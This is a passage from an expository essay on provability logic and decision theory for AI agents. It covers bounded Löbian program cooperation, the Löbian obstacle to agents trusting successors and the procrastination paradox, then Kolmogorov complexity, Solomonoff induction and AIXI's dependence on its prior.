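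For the versions without a budget, we can quickly show that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by using the chain of worlds from provability logic. That calculation relies on PA being unable to prove that a search fails. S can prove this when the search has a budget, so we need a different argument.

1. Exchange "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof in S. The result is another proof in S, of the same length, because the axioms treat the two constants alike.
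2. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. It therefore turns their match into the same match with the players' places swapped, and reverses both actions. This is possible only if the two programs act differently.
3. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and S is sound.
4. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

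The second step needs the most care. A sentence normally refers to a program by its code, which is a plain number. That number doesn't contain the two constants, so exchanging them would not turn a sentence about DupocBot into one about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that builds its code from the constants.

They also refute an example from the 2022 work, in which DIMCID was said to cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. A proof of p is easily extended to a proof of p ∨ q, so if p is provable, DIMCID defects and p is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is then provable for large k, so DIMCID defects against everyone. The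 mistake is natural if one reads "implies" as a claim about how the opponent would react, but ¬p → q is true whenever DIMCID defects, regardless of what the opponent does.

### Why nine pairings remain undecided

In each undecided pairing, one program's choice depends on whether it can prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails. A program called AntiBot shows that such a proof is not always available. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but S has no proof of this within the budget.

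CupodTrollBot is a more typical case. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates would also show that S has no short contradiction. If S had a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, it could prove anything within k symbols, including that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot would then defect. Adding a few lines to the proof of cooperation therefore gives a proof, k + O((log k)²) symbols long, that S has no contradiction of up to k − O(log k) symbols.

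Nobody knows whether S has a proof that short. The lower bound of n^ε allows one, but a polynomial upper bound does not guarantee one, because the bound could be 10k or k² symbols, which exceeds the budget. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and earns 3 points while CupodTrollBot loses 1.

The unlimited PrudentBot faced a similar problem and avoided it by using PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot has the same budget k for both of its checks, its matches against DupocBot and against itself are undecided. In both matches, the players cooperate if the proof that a search failed fits within k symbols, and defect if it doesn't. A larger budget for the second check should help, since Pudlák's upper bound suggests that some fixed power of k is enough.

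The uncertainty has had little effect on the game-theoretic results so far. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with above-average scores became more common. Two pairings were undecided. When they assumed that the proofs of failure do not fit within the search limit, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed the opposite, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

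### How large the budget must be

The results for "large enough k" do not specify how large k must be. Duclaux and colleagues often use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that a proof exists, but the theorem gives no information about the proof's length. They also show that a proof in their system is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so k must exceed the length of "the opponent cooperates with me", including the descriptions of both programs.

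The general question, which Levine poses as an open problem, is how many symbols a theory might need to prove P if it proves □P → P with k symbols. In the standard proof of Löb's theorem, the main source of extra length is a step near the end, where the theory has to verify its own proof of the auxiliary sentence ψ. A polynomial bound on the length of that verification should therefore give a polynomial bound on the length of the proof of P. Levine asks for a bound with explicit constants for at least one standard system, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

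He also suggests a smaller project, which is to program a search for proofs in a weak theory, give it two specific agents, and record the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether that budget seems to grow polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

### Simulating the opponent instead

Some programs run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs, but they need a way to avoid simulating each other forever. TitForTatBot, from the Lean library, simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot and copies what it does there. This simulation always ends if the opponent's own computation does, but TitForTatBot is easy to exploit. For example, OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with it. But because TitForTatBot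 defects against DefectBot, OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

A better method is for a program to cooperate outright with probability, say, 0.1, and otherwise simulate how the opponent would play against it and copy the result. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends after about ten levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each of the others copies it, so both players cooperate every time. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.3 instead of 2.

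Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) characterize the equilibria that programs of this general kind can achieve. Levine reports that supporters consider simulation more robust than the approach based on Löb's theorem, and "less mind-bending". Simulation is also easier to implement, because running an opponent ten times usually takes far less computation than searching every proof of k symbols. However, it is somewhat exploitable. The program above cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten and so loses 0.1 points on average, whereas FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

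## Testing whether an agent can trust its successor

In their 2013 work on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that can rewrite itself or build its replacement can approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The name "tiling" refers to the same design repeating from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Under the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, an agent should judge its successor in general terms, without working out everything the successor will do. The reason is that an agent that could predict every choice of a smarter successor would already be as smart as it. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they would have played world-class chess themselves. They still knew from its code that it picked moves in order to win.

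The standard model of a rational agent violates this principle. It works backwards from the last decision to the first, so the first version of the agent has already computed what every later version will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this criticism in a January 2015 MIRI report on "Vingean reflection", which means reasoning reliably about smarter successors. The report reviews work on agents that use formal proofs instead. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would act only on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

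### Where the agent needs the reflection principle

Let T be the agent's theory, such as PA or the stronger set theory ZFC, and let S(b) be the sentence "action b serves the goal". The agent takes an action b only if it has a proof of S(b) in T. It can build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but first it must prove in T that whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

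1. The agent reads the successor's code. T proves, for every b, that if the successor takes b, then □S(b).
2. The agent needs a different conclusion: if the successor takes b, then S(b).
3. To get from one to the other, it needs □S(b) → S(b) for every action b that it cannot rule out in advance.

The Vingean principle rules out the agent knowing which action its successor will take. If the agent did know, it could look for a proof of S(b) directly and skip the third step.

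The third step is the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it already proves S(b), so T would have to prove that all these actions serve the goal. If one of them is cutting the power to a hospital, and T proves that this does not serve the goal, then T would be inconsistent.

The agent might instead try to prove that the successor will never find a proof in favour of cutting the power. But a consistent T cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in T. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, forces the agent to reject a successor exactly as reliable as itself.

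In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) find the same gap in a more cautious design. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component can suggest another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

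To approve a successor of this kind, the agent must show that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback. This again requires the agent to trust proofs it has not seen. If the agent's theory could prove its own soundness, Löb's theorem would yield a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

### The procrastination paradox

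Fallenstein and Soares also show how an agent that trusts itself too freely can go wrong. This agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. In each round it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice in the next round with the same code. Pressing is its fallback. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait. In the next round, I will either press the button or wait again.
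2. If I press it, I reach the goal.
3. If I wait, I will have a proof that waiting still leads to a press.
4. Whatever I prove is true, so a press will follow in that case too.
5. Waiting therefore does as well as pressing, and I may wait.

The agent waits, and since every later round is the same, it never presses the button.

The fourth step is the reflection principle. The informal argument requires only an agent that trusts its later reasoning enough. By Löb's theorem the agent's theory is inconsistent, which may make a bad decision seem unsurprising, but the argument doesn't rely on a contradiction or on any detail of formal proofs.

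An agent that uses ZFC cannot take the fourth step, so it fails to justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

Making the agent impatient also helps. If each round of delay cut the value of a press by a tenth, the argument would show only that waiting is worth at least 0.9 times as much as pressing now, which would not justify waiting.

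### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest approach is a descending tower of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ, which consists of the axiom ∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)) for every formula φ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

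Starting at a higher level delays running out of levels but doesn't prevent it. An agent could start at level ω, above all the finite levels, but its successor would have to use a theory at some finite level, leaving only finitely many levels below it. The same problem arises from any ordinal starting level, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors can also prove less mathematics, which makes this a poor model of self-improvement. For example, if the tower starts from PA instead of ZFC, the theory one level up proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, while PA does not.

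Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a tower of theories in which each theory trusts the next, meaning that Tₙ has the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ as an axiom. No theory in the tower has its own reflection principle as an axiom, but T₀ is still inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. So T₀ proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, T₁ is too. The reflection principle for T₁ also lets T₀ prove that T₁ is consistent. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

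They repaired the tower by building the theories on PA and having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory can check this for any particular n, so the trust is available whenever an agent needs it. But raising all the indices at once now requires proving the condition for every n, which amounts to proving that ZFC is consistent, and PA cannot prove that.

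This allows an endless line of successors with no loss of strength, but it requires the agents to believe that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. If we add the consistency of ZFC to T₀, the argument about raising indices works again and the resulting theory is inconsistent, so T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares report a version without false beliefs, an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory proves the reflection principle for the next, but only for statements of the form "this computable check succeeds at every time t." If the environment is computable, the check can be "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world." "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite stretch of waiting refutes it, so the restriction blocks the argument for procrastination.

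The restriction is less severe than it looks, because many goals that add up rewards over time can be put in the required form. Suppose the reward in each round i lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight γᵢ, and the weights have a finite sum. Let rᵢ(a) and rᵢ(f) be the rewards in round i from a proposed action a and from the fallback f. The claim that a is at least as good as f over all time is then equivalent to the claim that, for all s and t,

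Σ_{i≤s} γᵢrᵢ(a) + Σ_{i>s} γᵢ ≥ Σ_{i≤t} γᵢrᵢ(f).

The left side counts the rewards from a up to round s and the maximum reward for every later round. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers, each case is a finite calculation.

Fallenstein also devised an approach called parametric polymorphism, which uses a single theory throughout. We add a constant κ to the language of arithmetic without specifying which number it stands for, and add the axiom

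κ > 0 → (□φ → φ⁻)

for every φ, where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. The box means provability in this same theory, so the axiom is a slightly weakened form of self-trust.

Induction on the value of κ shows that the theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom holds trivially. Suppose all the axioms hold when κ is n. Then everything the theory proves also holds when κ is n. The new axiom requires this when κ is n + 1, so all the axioms hold for n + 1.

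Now suppose an agent takes an action only if it proves that no harm will follow for κ steps, and it is considering a successor with the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the successor will have a proof that its action is harmless for κ steps, and the agent can conclude that the action is harmless for κ − 1 steps. Adding the agent's own step gives κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor.

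Since the proof holds whatever number κ stands for, we can conclude, reasoning outside the agents' formal system, that the agents do no harm for any number of steps, though the agents themselves never prove this. The method also blocks procrastination. To justify waiting, an agent would have to prove that the button will be pressed within κ steps, which it can't do because κ might be 0, and then the button would have to be pressed now.

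It is unclear what κ would mean to an agent, or what believing this theory would involve. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI summer workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory" even though they handle both the obstacle and the paradox. According to the summary, it became harder to see what was wrong with these solutions because there was no longer an example problem they failed to solve.

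### Whether the problem is only about proofs

Real agents are unlikely to demand a proof before every action. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The usual proof relies on condition D2, which can fail for probabilities. If □A means that the agent gives A a probability of at least 0.9, the agent can give 0.9 to both A and A → B but only 0.8 to B.

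Armstrong did not go on to prove that probabilistic agents tile. In the discussion of the tiling paper that year, the main reply from one of its defenders was that probabilities weaken the proof that self-trust is impossible but don't prove that it is possible. The procrastination paradox supports this reply. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it falls into the paradox in almost the same form. Replacing proofs with probabilities is therefore not enough by itself to avoid the paradox, though other probabilistic agents might avoid it.

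The obstacle also extends to knowledge and belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions as provability. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ". If the agent can also form self-referential sentences like the ψ in Löb's proof, then it knows every sentence. One could keep such sentences out of the language, but Ahrenbach objects that human-like agents can form them.

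A sceptic in the 2013 discussion asked for a practical example of a self-modification that would go wrong. The defender suggested offering an agent ten dollars to destroy itself. An agent that cannot conclude that its future choices will serve its goal has trouble seeing what it would lose by accepting. The sceptic answered that this seemed to be a problem only for agents that use proofs. The sceptic also argued that AI developers would either never need a solution or find one in the course of ordinary work, since evolution had produced humans who manage without one.

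The defender replied that people might build powerful systems before they had a good framework for understanding them. This is a stronger reason to study self-trust in general than to study the Löbian obstacle in particular, and the sceptic remained unconvinced that the obstacle was the right place to start.

According to a later proposal to "escape" the obstacle, the obstacle does not exist. Every agent that uses a logic L has to assume that L is sound, or it would have no reason to act on its own proofs. In the proposal, this assumption lies outside L and covers every proof in L, including a successor's.

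A critic replied that an agent with this assumption is in effect using a stronger logic, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. It can trust agents that use L, but not agents that, like itself, use L′.

The proposer answered that a successor does not need the extra belief, since it only has to produce proofs in L. But then the successor has fewer beliefs to reason from than the agent that built it, as in the descending tower. If the first agent must also justify its own decisions in L, it cannot justify building the successor at all. The proposer thought trust should not be defined in a way that stops an agent from trusting itself, and treated whether a successor acts on its proofs as a separate problem.

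The critic later regretted insisting on one definition of trust, and noted that the original paper had claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to pose an obstacle. The objection still looks right, because the proposal changes how the agent is described but gives it no new rule for deciding whether to delegate.

### Proving that a safety proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes what the agent has to prove. A program can be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. We want a program that takes the chocolate, and we want every later program in any chain of its successors to take it too.

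A program is good if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors starting from it takes the chocolate. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when the theory proves good(Y), written □good(Y). To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof that it accepts only good programs, which requires proving □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. If Y is a program that refuses the chocolate, the theory refutes good(Y), so it would have to prove that good(Y) has no proof, which a consistent theory cannot do.

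Payor replaces "good" with a weaker property, which we can call good*:

good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good*(Y).

The definition refers to itself only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that a predicate satisfying it exists. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y). For this program, the second half of the definition becomes "for every Y, if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y)", which is trivially true. The theory therefore proves that the program is good*, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

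It also accepts the first design and every successor that the first design would have accepted. It does not accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof of good*(Y) exists. That would require going from □□good*(Y) to □good*(Y), and the theory still can't prove that this step is valid.

We need soundness to conclude that successors actually keep taking the chocolate. If the theory is sound, the proof accompanying each accepted successor is correct, so the successor takes the chocolate and accepts only others with such proofs. The agent never makes this argument itself.

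Payor calls the method brittle and says someone had suggested it 13 years earlier. A reader objected that the definition might have many solutions, in which case agents using different ones would reject each other. The reader withdrew the objection after realizing that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

Whether the method works depends on the kind of goal. In the chocolate example, a good* program must take the chocolate *and* have provably good* successors. Suppose the goal is instead to press a button at some point, and a program counts as acceptable if it presses the button *or* hands over to a provably acceptable successor. A program that always waits and hands over to a copy of itself is then acceptable exactly when it is provably acceptable. The sentence saying that it is acceptable is therefore a Henkin sentence and has a proof, so the program counts as acceptable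 even though it never presses the button.

Another reader suggested accepting a small risk at each step, with the risks shrinking fast enough that the whole chain almost certainly holds. For example, risks that start at 0.5 percent and halve at each step add up to 1 percent. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need something like this, but asked what would justify trusting the probabilities.

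### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, says that an agent trusts a later decision-maker if, given the chance, the agent does not prefer to modify that decision-maker. The paper studies updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

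Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and most decision theories recommend refusing. Before the toss, however, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that follows one of these theories would want to rewrite itself to pay on heads. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

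The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a policy, or a response to every possible observation, all at once. The theorem assumes fairness, which means that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it and so has the same utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every decision and no decision-maker has to trust another.

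UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, maximizing expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it had before any observation. Its choices can therefore coordinate badly. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red. Such an agent could gain by changing its decision procedure, so a tiling theorem has to assume that such coordination failures do not arise.

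The second theorem does this by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its responses, taken alone, is at least as good as the agent's. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent's trust in itself follows directly from it. Their third theorem lets the agent reason about its own decision procedure instead. That theorem covers only self-modifications that change the response to one other observation and do not force further modifications.

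Suppose that when the agent observes o, it can take an action m that fixes its response to another observation o′ as x. Let m̂ be an ordinary action that looks the same as m from outside.

1. By a version of the fairness assumption, m is worth as much as m̂ would be if the agent were going to respond to o′ with x anyway.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of responses to o and o′ in which the response to o is not a self-modification.
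3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that pair by choosing its response to o and leaving the response to o′ to the same maximization, even if it does not know what the maximization will select. This assumption is called Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. Two more assumptions state that this selection agrees with what UDT 1.0 would choose at o′, and that the agent knows it follows UDT 1.0. Leaving the response to the maximization is therefore the same as leaving it to its later self.
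5. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as m.

The theorem is partly consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent need not know what it will do at o′. But the third step requires the agent either to know how good its response will be or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the principle.

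A logically omniscient agent, which knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, would not face the difficulty, because it could work out the result of any maximization at once. A real agent needs time for the calculation and its estimate may be too low, so it might prefer to fix the response in advance. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which raise further problems of self-reference.

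All three theorems show only that the agent has no *strict* preference for modifying itself, so it may be indifferent. They also hold for any utility function, so a UDT agent with harmful goals has no more reason to modify itself than one with good goals.

Demski and colleagues want to replace omniscience with a version of logical induction. The main difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and a UDT agent bases its decisions on those early beliefs. They conjecture that extra conditions on the inductor would allow a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

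## Predicting with Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

A UDT agent uses a prior to make decisions, but UDT does not specify which one. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

### Complexity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine U, which can run the programs of every other machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

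The programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, for example, 011 is not. The machine can then detect where a program ends without an end marker. It also follows that the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs is at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. If a fair coin is flipped forever, the chance that the flips begin with a given program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The flips can begin with at most one program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

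By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. U can run programs for another machine V if we put a fixed c-bit header describing V in front of them. The header followed by V's shortest program for x makes U print x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c does not depend on x. If V is also universal, the same argument works with U and V swapped.

The choice of universal machine can change the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular string. For any string x and universal machine U, we can design another universal machine that prints x when given the one-bit program 0, and runs p on U when given 1 followed by a program p.

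Most strings cannot be compressed much on any machine. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^c of the strings has a complexity below n − c; for example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

### Why no program computes K

Suppose a program could compute K. Then, for any n, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with complexity above n. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Our program needs about 2 log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. For large n, that is less than n bits, so the program would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

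A machine can still find better and better upper bounds on K(x) by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument in 1974 to prove an incompleteness theorem. If a theory T is consistent and axiomatizable and contains Q, there is a number L such that T does not prove K(x) > L for any string x. The argument uses a program that searches T's proofs for a proof of K(x) > L for some x, and then prints that x. We choose L large enough that this program is shorter than L bits. If T proved any such sentence, the program would find one and print its x. T could prove that this finite run prints x, and so prove K(x) ≤ L, which would make T inconsistent.

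Yet K(x) > L is true for all but finitely many strings. We can almost certainly produce an unprovable truth by flipping a coin a few million times and writing down that the result has complexity above L. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that for Python programs L is under 10 kilobytes. Its example is a film of the universe's first billion years at atomic resolution. Surely no Python program that small could generate the film, but ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove this. L depends on the machine and the coding, so it does not measure a theory's strength.

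In 2010, Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz derived Gödel's second theorem from Chaitin's. Suppose PA proves its own consistency. PA can then prove that it never proves K(x) > L for any x. Let N be one more than the number of programs of at most L bits, and consider the numbers from 1 to N.

1. At least one of them has complexity above L, since there are too few short programs to print them all.
2. If exactly one did, PA could identify it by running the short programs until they had printed all the others. PA would then prove that its complexity exceeds L, which PA has just ruled out. So there are at least two.
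3. If there were exactly two, PA could identify both in the same way. So there are at least three, and so on up to N.

PA would prove that even the number 1 has complexity above L, which it can also refute. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

### Building the predictor

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and before each one we must state the probability that it will be a 1. A hypothesis ν assigns each string x the probability ν(x) that the sequence starts with x. Solomonoff's predictor M is a weighted sum of hypotheses,

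M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. By Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1. The forecast for the next bit is M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x), as in Bayes' rule.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two hypotheses. "Every bit is 1" takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. "The bits are fair coin flips" takes 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4. After the string 111, the first hypothesis contributes 1/8 and the second contributes 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore (1/8 + 1/64) / (1/8 + 1/32) = 0.9.

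The obvious choice is to include every computable probability distribution. But no machine can list exactly these, for the same reason that none can list exactly the programs that always halt. Leonid Levin's solution, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes as a slight extension of the class, was to admit hypotheses that lose probability along the way. Imagine a program that uses coin flips to generate a sequence. It may get stuck after printing x, so we can require only that

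ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

A function with this property, and with a total probability of at most 1, is called a semimeasure. The missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends after x. A machine can list all the semimeasures that programs generate in this way without determining which programs get stuck. The list includes every computable distribution.

We can also define M(x) more directly, as the probability that a universal machine prints a string starting with x when we feed it random bits. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

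### The error bound

Let μ be the true source, and suppose it is computable. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). So, for every x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance. To turn it into an error bound, we score each forecast by its log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 always has a loss of one bit. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the losses add. The total loss is −log₂ μ(x) for someone who knows μ, and at most −log₂ M(x) for someone who predicts with M. By dominance, the second total exceeds the first by at most K(μ) bits.

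Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe μ.

1. M's total log-loss exceeds μ's by at most 100 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion.
2. In natural logarithms, this is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between the two forecasts at each step is at most half the expected excess loss in these units. The total expected squared error is therefore at most about 35.
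4. M's forecast can differ from the true probability by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,470 steps on average, because each such step adds more than 0.01 to the total.

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the squared-error bound as ½ ln 2 · K(μ). Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) gives a bound twice as large because it adds the squared errors for both possible bits. If the source is deterministic, always guessing the bit to which M assigns the higher probability leads to at most 100 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to M's loss.

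The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After n ones in a row, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0. This probability is higher at n = 2^20 than at a typical number of similar size, because 2^20 has a short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd.

The bound can also be far above the actual error. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one 512 × 512 color image forever. A random image of this size has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the bound allows millions of errors, although anyone who has seen the image a few times can predict the rest. They prove a better bound for predictions made after x, which depends on how many further bits are needed to describe μ once x is known.

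Dominance holds even if the true source is uncomputable. On any sequence, M's total log-loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's description.

### AIXI adds action

Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, uses the same mixture to choose actions. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is now an environment, which gives the probabilities of percepts given the agent's actions. Let ξ be the mixture of all these environments, weighted as before. For an agent that lives for two steps, AIXI picks the first action a₁ that maximizes

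Σ_{e₁} max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} (r₁ + r₂) ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the percepts and r₁ and r₂ the rewards in them. It averages over what the environment might do and assumes that it will choose its own later action in the same way. Longer lifetimes add more layers, usually with a discount on later rewards.

Learning is harder for an agent that acts, such as AIXI, than for a sequence predictor, which observes the correct answer whatever it forecast. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behavior but generally not the value of actions it never tries.

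### Dependence on the reference machine

Switching to a different universal machine changes K(μ), and so the error bound, by at most a constant, but the forecasts can be almost anything until the data outweigh that constant. Hutter replies that we should put all our scientific knowledge in front of the sequence and predict the continuation of this much longer string. This helps if we compare only machines that can simulate each other with short programs, but it does not determine which machines to start with.

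*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the usual replies to two objections are incompatible. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all versions of M converge, and the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. But no computable approximation converges as M does. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor at each step and output whichever bit it gives the lower probability. Because the resulting sequence is computable, M learns to predict it, while the approximation never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2.

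I think the dilemma succeeds against anyone who offers M as a practical method. It is a weaker objection to Solomonoff's own description of M as a "gold standard", since a standard can be useful even if nothing computable meets it.

For AIXI, the choice of machine can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Now let AIXI use the mixture

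ξ′ = ½ν + 0.05ξ.

Some universal machine produces this mixture, and the mixture still gives every environment a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so observations don't change their relative weights and the agent keeps giving ν a probability of about 0.91. The expected value of deviating is at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will therefore follow π forever as long as the expected value of doing so stays above 0.1.

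With such a prior, AIXI could earn rewards for predicting bits and yet stick to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. (An AIXI that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because the threat of later punishment has no effect on it.)

These examples undermine the usual claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward across all environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI, but on another machine AIXI can score close to the lowest, and doing nothing can score close to the highest. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. But so is every other policy, because for each one there are environments that give it high reward and give the others low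 reward.

*Bad Universal Priors* also describes an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime. This prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

One might exclude bad machines by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short headers, but then we have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude many of them, since the dogmatic machine above can simulate the original one with only 4 extra bits.

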